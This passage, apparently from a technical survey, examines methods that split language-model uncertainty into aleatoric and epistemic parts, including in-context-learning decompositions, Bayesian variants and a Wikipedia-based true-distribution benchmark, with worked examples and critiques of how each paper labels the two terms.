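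Walha and colleagues used a different kernel setting for AmbigInst than for the other datasets. The setting, γ, determines how quickly similarity falls with distance, and they used 100 on AmbigInst and 1 everywhere else. They chose the higher value because the AmbigInst answers lie close together. Many are the same list of words in a different order, and about 60% of the distances between answers were below 0.4. With the usual form of this kernel, exp(−γd²), two answers at a distance of 0.4 have a similarity of 0.85 when γ is 1 and practically zero when γ is 100. If the two are equally common, the entropy rises from about 0.38 bits to 1 bit. At the higher setting, the kernel treats most differing answers as completely different, which is nearly the all-or-nothing rule that the method was meant to replace. The largest gains may therefore come more from reliably separating reordered lists than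 from measuring differences in meaning more finely.

Walha and colleagues tested how well the spectral total detects wrong answers on 300 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. As in the original paper, they used paraphrases in place of clarifications. On TriviaQA, the spectral total scored 0.919 with Phi-4 and 0.848 with Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 0.895 and 0.828 for clarification ensembling. On Natural Questions, both methods scored about 0.82 with Phi-4 and 0.75 with Llama 4 Maverick.

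For the question-answering datasets, they told the answering model to guess at random when it didn't know the answer, and never to refuse. This should make the remainder more informative than in the original method, because ignorance can then show up as a spread of guesses, provided the model doesn't keep making the same guess. They describe the remainder as epistemic uncertainty that reflects the model's limitations "independent of input ambiguity". But they evaluated only the aleatoric and total scores, so it is untested whether the remainder tracks what a model doesn't know, as it is for input clarification ensembling.

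## Treating the examples in a prompt as the source of aleatoric uncertainty

A researcher can also change the worked examples that come before a question instead of clarifying the question itself. A large language model can often pick up a task from a few demonstrations in the prompt (in-context learning), such as five sentences labelled with the emotion each expresses, before a sixth that it must label. The model's weights stay the same, and its answer can depend heavily on which demonstrations the prompt contains. In *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried to separate that dependence from uncertainty that comes from the model itself. A user who gets a wrong answer would then know whether to change the examples or the model.

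Ling and colleagues started from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). During training, a model predicts text better if it infers what kind of document the text comes from. On this account, the model does the same with the demonstrations in a prompt, inferring a hidden "concept" that they share and using it to answer the new question. Ling and colleagues call this Bayesian reading "more of a hypothesis", but their split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on it.

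### The formula and the answer matrix

Write z for the hidden concept and Θ for the model's parameters and settings. The demonstration-based decomposition is

H(Y|x,Θ) = I(Y;z|Θ) + E_z[H(Y|x,z,Θ)]

where x is the whole prompt, including its demonstrations. Ling and colleagues call the first term on the right aleatoric, because they attribute it to the demonstrations, and the second epistemic, because they attribute it to the model. As in input clarification ensembling, the disagreement term gets the name that the Bayesian decomposition gives to the average entropy. They cite Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, for the use of mutual information to measure aleatoric uncertainty. But Wimmer and colleagues describe the opposite convention, with mutual information as the epistemic measure, and go on to criticise it.

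To estimate the two terms, Ling and colleagues draw several sets of demonstrations from a task's training data (four in their experiments) and put each set in front of the same question. The model produces ten candidate answers for each set. They find the token that names the label in each answer, combine the probabilities of these tokens across the ten answers, and rescale them to add up to 1. This gives one column of an "answer matrix", which has a row for each label and a column for each set. Here is an invented example with two labels.

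| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Sadness | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 1 |

The average entropy of the columns, 0.469 bits, is the "epistemic" part, and the other 0.531 bits of the pooled entropy are the "aleatoric" part. For two equally plausible networks with these predictions, the Bayesian decomposition gives the opposite labels, with 0.469 bits aleatoric and 0.531 bits epistemic.

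The estimate also varies the prompt by drawing new demonstrations, whereas the formula holds the prompt x fixed and varies the concept z according to p(z|x), the distribution of possible concepts given that prompt. Every set of demonstrations comes from the same training data and illustrates the same task, so all of them should point to the same concept. Disagreement between the columns therefore shows how much the answer depends on which examples the researcher picked, not how much doubt about the task remains given a single prompt. That doubt can be large even when the columns agree.

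### Whether decoding settings can replace a posterior

The second term is epistemic in even roughly the Bayesian sense only if something serves as the uncertain parameters. Ling and colleagues assume that the answer is a deterministic function of the input, the concept z and Θ. Taken literally, this assumption makes the second term zero, because nothing can vary once z and Θ are fixed. Their estimate is above zero because they pool ten answers for each set and treat each answer as if it came from a different draw of Θ. They acknowledge in their appendix that they "cannot actually 'sample' model weights".

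The ten answers come from beam search, which extends the most probable partial answers by one token at each step and keeps the best ten. Ling and colleagues describe it as a form of importance sampling from the posterior, since it concentrates on high-probability answers. But all ten answers come from a single network, so the differences among them are aleatoric under the Bayesian decomposition. The answers can't show what the network would have predicted if training had ended with different weights.

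For models that don't disclose token probabilities, the appendix gives a version based on variance, in which Θ stands for settings such as temperature. It labels the variance of the average answer across settings epistemic and the average variance within a setting aleatoric. The disagreement term is therefore epistemic in this version, where it measures disagreement across values of Θ, but aleatoric in the entropy version, where it measures disagreement across demonstrations. The variance version has the Bayesian form, but temperature is a poor substitute for parameters.

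Suppose a network gives "fear" a probability of 0.9 at the normal temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 this becomes 0.988, and at 2 it becomes 0.75. Averaging over those two settings produces 0.107 bits of disagreement. A researcher who chose temperatures closer together would get less disagreement without having learned anything about the network. A posterior over parameters would narrow as the training data grew, whereas the researcher chooses the range of temperatures.

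Ling and colleagues don't always separate the two sources of uncertainty. In a case study, they gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 a sentence about feeling fearful and unsafe, with demonstrations that expressed a mixture of emotions. The aleatoric score was 0.372 and the epistemic score was 0.171. They explain the high aleatoric score by the variety of answers that beam search returned, but that variety is supposed to represent Θ and so should count toward the epistemic score.

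### Results with Llama 2

The main experiments tested Llama 2, an open model from 2023, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on five classification datasets. Three are for classifying sentiment (Emotion, Financial Phrasebank and the film reviews of SST-2), CoLA is for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and AG News is for classifying news stories by topic. Ling and colleagues selected demonstrations either at random or with at least one for every label, and measured how well each uncertainty score ranked misclassified examples above correctly classified ones. The AUROCs for the 70-billion-parameter model with every label represented were as follows.

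| Dataset | Accuracy | "Epistemic" score | "Aleatoric" score | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 59.2% | 0.721 | 0.693 | 0.689 |
| Financial Phrasebank | 53.7% | 0.804 | 0.659 | 0.649 |
| SST-2 | 93.8% | 0.851 | 0.697 | 0.679 |
| CoLA | 85.2% | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.613 |
| AG News | 83.8% | 0.662 | 0.571 | 0.532 |

The average entropy (the paper's epistemic score) beat the disagreement term in 26 of the 30 combinations of dataset, model size and selection method, and beat semantic entropy in 27. It is evidently useful for finding errors on these tasks. This doesn't establish that it measures missing knowledge, because a sentence that could reasonably express either fear or sadness would also produce high entropy, and the model's answers to it would often be marked wrong.

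The results also don't show that splitting the uncertainty helped. The comparison omits the obvious baseline, the entropy of the pooled answers, which is the sum of the two terms. The average entropy also had the advantage of using four prompts, which should reduce some of the noise from any single prompt.

In a further comparison on Emotion with the 13-billion-parameter model, the AUROC reported in the text is 0.68 for the aleatoric score and 0.59 for the epistemic score. The main results are almost exactly the reverse, with 0.681 to 0.686 for epistemic and 0.585 to 0.599 for aleatoric, so the labels are probably swapped in one of the two places.

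### Off-topic demonstrations

If the disagreement term measures problems with the demonstrations, it should detect demonstrations that are unrelated to the task. Ling and colleagues tested this by asking the 13-billion-parameter model to label sentences from the Emotion dataset after showing it grammar examples from CoLA. The disagreement term distinguished these prompts from ones with proper demonstrations with an AUROC of only 0.607, while the average entropy reached 0.941. With financial-sentiment examples, which are closer to the task, the scores were 0.682 and 0.935.

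So the score meant to reflect the model detected bad demonstrations far better than the disagreement term did. Ling and colleagues suggest that the disagreement term does worse because demonstrations already vary a lot. Another explanation is that it measures differences between sets, and four sets of grammar examples are all unhelpful in much the same way. If each set leads the model to give fear and sadness equal probability, every column of the matrix is 50/50. The disagreement is then zero and the average entropy is 1 bit, even though the demonstrations cause all of the uncertainty.

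Off-topic demonstrations also reduced the disagreement term's ability to detect errors to about chance. Its AUROC for misclassification fell from 0.585 to 0.501 with randomly selected demonstrations, and from 0.599 to 0.497 when every label was represented. The AUROC of the average entropy barely changed, from 0.681 to 0.671 and from 0.686 to 0.673. A user therefore cannot tell from either term whether the uncertainty comes from the examples or the model, even though the two terms were separated for that purpose. A high average entropy could come from a weak model, a borderline sentence or four irrelevant sets of examples.

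### The objection that the labels are reversed

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, argue that the two labels should be swapped. They call uncertainty epistemic if an available experiment can reduce it. The average entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after a set of demonstrations has been chosen. With the decoding settings fixed, choosing demonstrations does not remove it, but it is labelled epistemic. The disagreement term is labelled aleatoric, the name usually given to irreducible uncertainty, even though it is the average reduction in entropy from learning which set is in use.

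They trace the mistake to the habit of using "epistemic" as shorthand for uncertainty from the model and "aleatoric" for uncertainty from the data. The habit arose because in most machine learning the dataset is fixed and only the parameters vary. Demonstrations are data too, so the shorthand makes their uncertainty aleatoric. But the shorthand only works when the data is fixed, and a user can replace the demonstrations in a prompt in seconds.

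The 2024 paper came out before this objection, but its assumption of a deterministic function partly answers it. If the input, the concept and Θ together determine the answer, any spread that remains once the demonstrations are fixed must come from Θ. If Θ really were the parameters, that spread would also be epistemic in the Bayesian sense. This defence fails in practice because the ten answers from beam search are not draws of the parameters, and because a borderline sentence can have two defensible labels no matter how well anyone knows the parameters.

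Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also propose using the disagreement term to improve prompts, by looking for the demonstrations that lower the entropy most for a given question. However, a large drop in entropy does not guarantee a better answer, because five examples all labelled "sadness" might make a model very sure that the sixth sentence is sad too, regardless of its content. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add that decoding settings could be treated as another source of reducible uncertainty, separate from the demonstrations. This seems to describe those settings better than a posterior over parameters does.

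### Treating the task as the unknown parameter

It is possible to apply the Bayesian formula to in-context learning without reversing its labels. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, let θ stand for the task and treat the demonstrations D as the training data. Then

H(Y|x,D) = E_θ[H(Y|x,θ)] + I(Y;θ|x,D)

where x is now the question alone and the average is over tasks that are plausible given D. The first term is aleatoric and the second epistemic, as usual. The epistemic term is the uncertainty that comes from having too few demonstrations, and the action that reduces it is adding more. Jayasekera and colleagues remark that Ling and colleagues also assume a Bayesian approach but use "alternative non-standard definitions".

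A theorem of de Finetti justifies using θ. If a model's joint predictions for a sequence of examples don't depend on the order of the examples, they match the predictions of some Bayesian model in which the examples are independent given an unknown parameter θ. The theorem proves that θ exists but doesn't show how to find it, so nobody can sample tasks and average over them directly.

Jayasekera and colleagues get around this with an extra question Z. The model supplies possible answers U to it, with their probabilities, and the researcher adds the extra question to the prompt with each of these answers in turn. The average entropy of the original answer is then at least as large as the true aleatoric term:

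E_U[H(Y|x,U,Z,D)] ≥ E_θ[H(Y|x,θ)]

An imagined answer to an extra question provides some information about the task, but never more than knowing the task itself, so the average uncertainty that remains is never below the true aleatoric uncertainty. The researcher tries several extra questions and uses the lowest average as the aleatoric estimate. Subtracting this estimate from the total uncertainty gives an epistemic estimate that is never too high.

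Suppose the demonstrations leave two equally plausible tasks, under which the answer is "yes" with probability 0.9 and 0.1. The true split is 0.469 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.531 bits of epistemic. If the extra question repeats the original and the imagined answer is "yes", the first task becomes nine times as likely as the second, and the probability of another "yes" rises to 0.82, with an entropy of 0.680 bits. An imagined "no" gives the same entropy by symmetry. The method therefore gives 0.680 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.320 bits of epistemic. With two imagined answers the figures would be 0.589 and 0.411, and with more they would approach the true split. Jayasekera and colleagues used only one extra question at a time in their experiments to keep the search manageable.

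Real language models do not satisfy the theorem's condition. Reordering the demonstrations often changes the answer, as Xie and colleagues also found in experiments with artificial data. Jayasekera and colleagues therefore average the predictions over shuffled orders. They also average the prediction over imagined answers to each extra question, and discard the question if this average differs too much from the prediction made without it. In a Bayesian model, the two would be equal. They acknowledge that passing this check does not guarantee Bayesian behaviour.

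On artificial data, the split behaves as it should. With 15 demonstrations, Qwen2.5-14B's epistemic uncertainty was low near the demonstrated points and higher further away, while its aleatoric uncertainty peaked at the boundary between the two classes. With more demonstrations, epistemic uncertainty fell and aleatoric uncertainty stayed fairly steady.

Practical tests gave less consistent results. In one, the model repeatedly chose among five buttons, one of which paid out more often than the others. Each choice balanced the expected reward against a bonus for uncertainty. When the best button paid out 80% of the time and the others 60%, a bonus based on epistemic variance led to an average regret (the shortfall from always pressing the best button) of 0.050, compared with 0.076 for total variance. In the worst 30% of runs, the figures were 0.092 and 0.199. But when the buttons paid out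 70% and 50% of the time, total variance led to a lower average regret with the same size of bonus, 0.035 compared with 0.068 for epistemic variance.

Another test measured how well the scores detected yes-or-no questions from a different dataset than the demonstrations. Across six pairings of datasets, the epistemic score beat the total score in four, but its AUROC ranged from 0.395 to 0.780 and was below 0.5 in three. The method follows the Bayesian formula much more closely than the answer matrix does, but it is not yet a dependable detector of unfamiliar questions.

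### Treating the weights as the unknown parameters

Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, keep θ as the network's weights and put approximate posteriors on them. This is feasible because their transformer is small (six layers) and they train it only on modular arithmetic. Each task has the form z = ax + by (mod p), meaning that z is the remainder when ax + by is divided by p. The prompt contains triples of x, y and z but never a or b, so the network has to infer the task from the examples.

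They compare two approximations. One learns a Gaussian distribution over all the weights during training, and the other fits a Gaussian to the last layer's weights after training. For both, they sample several sets of weights and apply the Bayesian decomposition with its usual labels.

They then varied the number of examples in the prompt from 1 to 32 without further training. Accuracy rose, and aleatoric uncertainty fell until it levelled off. Epistemic uncertainty rose at first and then dropped sharply. In this setting, adding examples reliably reduced aleatoric uncertainty, whereas in Jayasekera and colleagues' approach it should reduce epistemic uncertainty.

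To see why, suppose p is 5 and the only example is x = 1, y = 0, z = 2. This example shows that a is 2 but gives no information about b. For the question x = 0, y = 1, the answer is b, so five answers are equally likely and the total uncertainty is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

If the unknown is the task, all 2.32 bits are epistemic, because knowing a and b would settle the answer. If the unknown is the weights, and every plausible network has learned the arithmetic perfectly, then each network gives the same prediction, spread evenly over the five answers, so all 2.32 bits are aleatoric. Both results correctly apply the Bayesian formula. One more example in the prompt would remove the uncertainty, but more training data would not.

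The demonstration-based decomposition can label the uncertainty "epistemic", "aleatoric", or a mixture of the two. If no set of examples reveals b, the columns of the matrix are all flat and the 2.32 bits are labeled "epistemic", as they are when the task is the unknown. If some sets reveal b and others don't, part of the uncertainty is counted in the disagreement term and labeled "aleatoric".

Qchohi and Rossi also replaced some of the answers in the examples with random numbers. Both kinds of uncertainty rose with the amount of noise. The rise in aleatoric uncertainty slightly surprised them, because they expected corrupted examples mainly to make the task harder to infer and so raise epistemic uncertainty. That expectation fits a definition in which the task is unknown. If the unknown is instead the weights, a network that has learned to rely on its examples should give a flatter prediction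 when they contradict each other, which raises the average entropy.

### Measuring the response to noisy demonstrations

Adding noise on purpose also lets researchers test a decomposition directly, instead of judging it by how well it finds errors. Chung, Song and colleagues (2026) do this in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, using a new estimate of the aleatoric term. Like Ling and colleagues, they start from the hidden concept of Xie and colleagues, which they write as φ. But they call the mutual information between the answer and φ epistemic and the average entropy of the answer given φ aleatoric, which reverses Ling and colleagues' labels.

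Chung and colleagues look for the concept inside the network. A transformer has many attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a few of them seem to carry a summary of the task. To find these heads, the researchers scramble the labels in a prompt's demonstrations. They replace one head's activity with its average from correctly labelled prompts and measure the effect on the probability of the right answer. They keep the 20 heads with the largest effect.

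For a new prompt, they add up the activity of these heads at the last token and treat the resulting "self-function vector" as a sample of the concept. They inject the vector about a third of the way through the network and take the entropy of the resulting prediction as aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is the total entropy of the ordinary prediction minus this value.

The formula averages over many samples of φ, but Chung and colleagues use only one. They checked this choice on Llama 2 7B by averaging over up to 50 randomly built vectors, which changed the aleatoric estimate by about 2 to 3%. This supports using one sample to compute their score, but it doesn't show that the vectors are draws from a posterior, and Chung and colleagues acknowledge that this link is uncertain. With a single sample, there is also no disagreement between samples to measure, and the epistemic remainder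 can be negative if the injected vector makes the prediction less certain.

The tests use multiple-choice questions built from WordNet, a database of word meanings. One question is which of four options is a type of debris (the answer is "slack"). Chung and colleagues made two kinds of controlled change that should raise aleatoric uncertainty, and measured whether each score rose with the size of the change. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the score always rises and about 0 if there is no consistent trend.

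In the first test, every question had two correct options, but a growing share of the demonstrations had only one. Those single-answer demonstrations encourage the model to pick one of two equally good answers.

| Score | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-function vector | 0.640 | 0.435 | 0.292 |
| Total entropy | 0.514 | 0.426 | 0.208 |
| Method of Ling and colleagues | −0.093 | −0.097 | −0.380 |
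| Semantic entropy | −0.277 | −0.248 | −0.301 |

The uncertainty estimates from Ling and colleagues' method moved in the wrong direction on all three models. The new score had the highest correlations, but total entropy, which involves no decomposition, came close on the 13-billion-parameter model.

The second test mislabeled between 0 and 100% of the demonstrations, across five datasets and five models. The self-function vector had a higher correlation than Ling and colleagues' method in 21 of the 25 combinations. It beat total entropy in only 16, and in half of those the difference was less than 0.02. The clearest gains were with the largest model. With Llama 2 70B, the self-function vector's correlation on the WordNet questions was 0.798, compared with 0.734 for total entropy, but on AG News total entropy was higher, at 0.767 compared with 0.731. The self-function vector responds to noisy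 labels, but on most of these tasks total entropy responds nearly as well.

A good aleatoric score should also stay the same when only epistemic uncertainty changes. To test this, Chung and colleagues made the question look increasingly unfamiliar by rewording it and inserting stray symbols, as in "de!br$is". On the three Llama 2 models, the new score had the correlations closest to zero (0.148, 0.076 and 0.026). On Qwen2.5-7B, its correlation was 0.289, almost the same as total entropy (0.295) and well above Ling and colleagues' method (0.110).

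This change may not isolate epistemic uncertainty. Chung and colleagues chose it after trials on artificial data, where they measured both kinds of uncertainty with Jayasekera and colleagues' method. In the main text, they report that moving the question away from the demonstrated points raised epistemic uncertainty and left aleatoric uncertainty mostly unchanged. But in the appendix, they describe the same trial as showing stable epistemic and increasing aleatoric uncertainty.

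## Measuring uncertainty against the true distribution of answers

The Bayesian and prompting decompositions use only a model's own predictions, so a model that is certain of a wrong answer can score zero on every term. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, compare the predictions with the right answers instead. They assume that each question has a true distribution of answers, p*, and measure how far the model's distribution, p, is from it. I will call this the true-distribution decomposition:

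CE(p*,p) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

The left-hand side is the cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ p(y) over answers y drawn from the true distribution. The first term on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, which they call aleatoric. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p*(y) log₂ [p*(y)/p(y)], which they call epistemic and which is zero only when the two distributions match.

Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.9 for a fair coin. The aleatoric part is 1 bit, because the coin is fair, and the epistemic part is 0.737 bits, because the model's probability is wrong. Tomov and colleagues call the sum, 1.737 bits, total uncertainty. It is larger than the entropy of the model's prediction, which is 0.469 bits.

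The definition needs no posterior and works for a single model, so it also differs from the Bayesian split. A researcher who knows p* can compute the epistemic term, but a user deciding whether to trust a model has to estimate it without p*. Tomov and colleagues examine how well existing uncertainty scores estimate it.

They focus on questions with several valid answers, such as which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, and set aside ambiguity that a clarification could resolve. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between underspecified prompts ("Recommend me a good book") and precise ones that still have many valid answers, such as a request to prove a theorem.

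### When only one answer is right

If a question has one right answer, y*, the true distribution gives it a probability of 1. The aleatoric part is then zero, and the epistemic part reduces to −log₂ p(y*), where p(y*) is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Tomov and colleagues prove two results for this case that help explain why entropy works well on ordinary quiz questions.

High entropy guarantees some epistemic uncertainty, because a spread-out prediction can't give any answer a very high probability, including the right one. With four possible answers, a prediction with at least 1 bit of entropy gives no answer a probability above 0.81, so the epistemic part is at least −log₂ 0.81, or 0.30 bits. At the maximum entropy of 2 bits, all four answers are equally likely and the epistemic part is exactly 2 bits.

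Low entropy can't offer the same guarantee, because a model can be confident and wrong. The second result limits how often this happens:

P(EU ≤ −log₂ γ | H(p) ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − L / [−log₂(1 − γ) · P(H(p) ≤ δ)]

Here EU is the epistemic part, L is its average over all questions, δ is the entropy below which a prediction counts as confident, and γ is the lowest probability that a confident prediction can give its top answer. If δ is 0.469 bits, γ is 0.9. When a confident prediction is wrong, the model gives the right answer a probability of at most 0.1, so the epistemic part is at least 3.32 bits. If L is 0.5 bits and 80% of predictions are confident, such errors can make up at most 0.5/(3.32 × 0.8), or 19%, of the confident predictions, since any more would push L above 0.5 bits. In the other 81% or more of confident predictions, the epistemic part is at most 0.15 bits. This limit is useful only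 for a model that does well on the kind of question being asked.

Both results extend to ensembles. The mutual information between the answer and the parameters never exceeds the entropy of the averaged prediction. High mutual information therefore implies high entropy, which implies that the averaged prediction gives the right answer a low probability.

### When several answers are right

When a question has several right answers, high entropy may simply mean that the model has learned them all. For example, Tomov and colleagues use a question that asks for the name of one princess in *Frozen*, and they estimate the true probabilities as 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities has no epistemic uncertainty. If Anna were the only right answer, the same prediction would have −log₂ 0.33, or 1.6 bits, of epistemic uncertainty.

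They prove that this problem affects every score computed from the prediction alone. For any prediction p over K answers, the true distribution could be p itself, in which case the epistemic part is zero. It could also put all its probability on the answer that p makes least likely, in which case the epistemic part is at least log₂ K. A score computed from p alone has the same value in both cases.

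The proof shows that no such score can be right for every possible truth, but the scores may still be useful on average, depending on which questions people ask and how good the model is. Tomov and colleagues also point out that the difficulty comes from not knowing how much aleatoric uncertainty there is, rather than from its presence. If we knew that two answers were equally right, a 50/50 prediction would have no epistemic uncertainty and a 90/10 prediction would have 0.737 bits. Low entropy would then indicate high epistemic uncertainty, whereas high entropy indicates it when there is only one right answer.

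Ensembles have the same problem. Suppose three networks answer a question about the fire triangle, one always with "heat", one with "fuel" and one with "oxygen", and the true distribution is uniform over the three answers.

| Decomposition | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 |
| True-distribution, for the averaged prediction | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0 |

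The three networks disagree as much as possible, so the uncertainty is entirely epistemic under the Bayesian decomposition. But it is entirely aleatoric under the true-distribution decomposition, because the networks' average prediction matches the true distribution exactly.

The two definitions are more closely related than this example suggests. The Bayesian epistemic term equals the average divergence of each network from the ensemble's mean prediction, p̄:

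I(Y;θ|x) = E_θ[KL(p_θ‖p̄)]

If the true distribution p* were the output of one of the networks, chosen with its posterior probability, the Bayesian epistemic term would be the expected value of KL(p*‖p̄), and the Bayesian aleatoric term would be the expected value of H(p*). The Bayesian split is therefore the expected true-distribution split for someone who trusts the posterior.

In the counterexample, that trust is misplaced because the ensemble allows only "certainly heat", "certainly fuel" and "certainly oxygen", none of which is true. A posterior that included the uniform distribution would move towards it as varied answers appeared in the training data. The example is a valid objection to using mutual information to measure actual error, but it shows a bad posterior rather than a mistake in the Bayesian formula.

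### Earlier substitutes for the truth

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) had already used a larger model as a substitute for the unknown p* in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. In their example, the next word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" is nearly fixed, so a model's uncertainty there reflects missing knowledge, while "Vänern is" has many natural continuations. They measured a larger model's entropy on tokens where a small model was uncertain. They labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the larger model was confident, and "aleatoric-like" if the larger model was also uncertain.

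They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict these labels from the internal activity of the small model alone. The small model was the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and the text came from Wikipedia articles written after its training data ended. On tokens where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 with the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA as the reference and 0.93 with the 65-billion-parameter version. Thresholding the small model's entropy reached only 0.54. Without further training, the probe for the 30-billion-parameter reference scored 0.82 on code and 0.88 on a question-and-answer site.

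The researchers left out tokens on which the larger model had intermediate entropy, which made the task easier. When they included these tokens, accuracy with the 65-billion-parameter reference fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

The labels also depend on what the larger model has learned. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that if neither model has learned a fact, uncertainty about it counts as aleatoric-like, even though someone could look the fact up in a library. A still larger model might learn the fact, which would change the label. The uncertainty they call epistemic is therefore the uncertainty that switching to that particular larger model would reduce.

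*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same cross-entropy formula for each token, but its reference is the model itself with an ideal prompt. Searching for that prompt is infeasible, so the paper proves that the epistemic part is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal state and the state that the ideal prompt would produce. For questions about a supplied document, it approximates this distance with three features: relying on the document, understanding it and answering honestly. The resulting score improved error detection by up to 13 points over earlier methods, on a scale where 100 is perfect. But prompting doesn't change the weights, and the ideal prompt is one fixed text for all inputs, so the reference also lacks any fact that is in neither the weights nor that text. This "epistemic" part therefore measures only the lack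 of knowledge that better prompting could fix.

### Iterative prompting

Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, needed no reference because they asked the model the same question repeatedly. Each new prompt includes the model's earlier answers, as Sharma and David (2025) describe the method in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*. Seeing one right answer should not change the model's next answer if it knows all the right answers, but a model that is guessing may adopt whatever answer it sees in the prompt.

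The epistemic score is the mutual information between successive answers. Suppose a model is split evenly between two answers. If it stays at 50/50 after seeing one of them, the score is zero. If it repeats that answer 90% of the time, the score is 0.531 bits.

The method rests on the assumption that, in the true distribution, answers to the same question are independent: one person's answer of "heat" doesn't change what counts as a right answer for the next person. Write q for the model's joint distribution over two successive answers. Then

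KL(q‖p* × p*) ≥ I_q(Y₁;Y₂)

because the mutual information is the smallest possible divergence between q and any distribution in which the two answers are independent. A high score therefore proves that the model differs from the truth, whatever the truth is and however many right answers there are. This gets around the impossibility proof, which covers only scores computed from a single prediction, although the divergence here is for pairs of answers and runs in the opposite direction from KL(p*‖p).

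A low score proves much less, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores zero. A high score doesn't necessarily mean ignorance, either. Suppose a model knows all three parts of the fire triangle but avoids repeating an answer already in the prompt, choosing between the other two with equal probability. Its score is log₂ 3 − 1, or 0.585 bits. The bound still holds because the model's answers aren't independent, but that dependence comes from its conversational habits rather than ignorance. Tomov and colleagues raise a related objection, that models often follow a wrong statement in the prompt even when they have learned the right answer.

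Ahdritz and colleagues tested a similar idea on single tokens. They put a candidate token in the prompt, repeated the original text and measured how far the model's entropy fell. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this measure predicted the larger models' confidence with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.71. With Pythia, another family of open models, the AUROCs were 0.53 and 0.54, close to chance. Sharma and David adapted iterative prompting to computer code, grouping programs by what they do rather than how they are written. They describe the correlation between uncertainty and correctness as strong in their abstract but weak in their list of contributions.

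### Estimating the truth from Wikipedia

To test scores against KL(p*‖p) directly, Tomov and colleagues needed an estimate of p* for each question. They used how often English Wikipedia states each answer, in five steps:

1. GPT-4.1 mini rewrites a question with several answers so that it asks for just one. "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" becomes "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"
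2. The same model picks a keyword from the question.
3. A search finds every passage of Wikipedia that contains both the keyword and a given answer.
4. Gemma 3 12B checks whether each passage really states the fact. A passage that names Steve Jobs as Apple's chief executive doesn't count towards his having founded it.
5. The share of confirmed passages for each answer becomes its probability.

For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which the paper gives as probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The entropy is 1.58 bits.

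This produced two datasets. MAQA* has 468 questions from MAQA, a collection of questions with several answers, and AmbigQA* has 2,553 from AmbigQA. Researchers use the original AmbigQA to test whether a score detects ambiguous questions. AmbigQA* rewords the questions, adds estimated answer probabilities, and tests whether a score tracks the model's divergence from them, so AUROCs on the two versions are not comparable. A clarification may still be useful after the rewording. For example, the instructions for choosing keywords include a question about the legal age of marriage in the United States, with 18, 19 and 21 as answers, but naming the state would narrow them down.

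Tomov and colleagues checked the estimates against two other large collections of text, RedPajama and The Pile. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence was between 0.05 and 0.09, where 0 means the distributions are identical and 0.69 is the maximum in their units. The estimates therefore depend little on the choice of corpus.

That agreement doesn't show that the frequencies are the right target. Heat, fuel and oxygen are equally essential to a fire, so "oxygen" is as correct an answer as "fuel". The difference between 0.29 and 0.36 reflects what people write about. Tomov and colleagues argue that an ideal model with unlimited data would reproduce the frequencies in its training text, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown this for the frequencies they count. Reproducing those frequencies is also a questionable goal for a chat assistant, because the most frequently mentioned diabetes drug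 isn't necessarily the best one for a particular patient.

The choice of target affects the epistemic term in odd ways. Tomov and colleagues draw 30 samples from a model and assign a probability of 0.01 to any right answer that doesn't appear, which keeps the divergence finite. The table applies this rule to the fire triangle.

| Model's answers | Wrong answers | Entropy of answers (bits) | Epistemic part (bits) |
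|---|---|---|---|
| Same frequencies as Wikipedia | 0% | 1.58 | 0 |
| Heat, fuel, oxygen and carbon equally often | 25% | 2 | 0.42 |
| Always heat | 0% | 0 | 2.74 |
| Always carbon | 100% | 0 | 5.07 |

A model that always says "heat" is never wrong, yet it has over six times as much epistemic uncertainty as one that is wrong a quarter of the time. The definition measures how well a model reproduces the whole range of answers, not how likely its next answer is to be right.

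### Scores with and without several right answers

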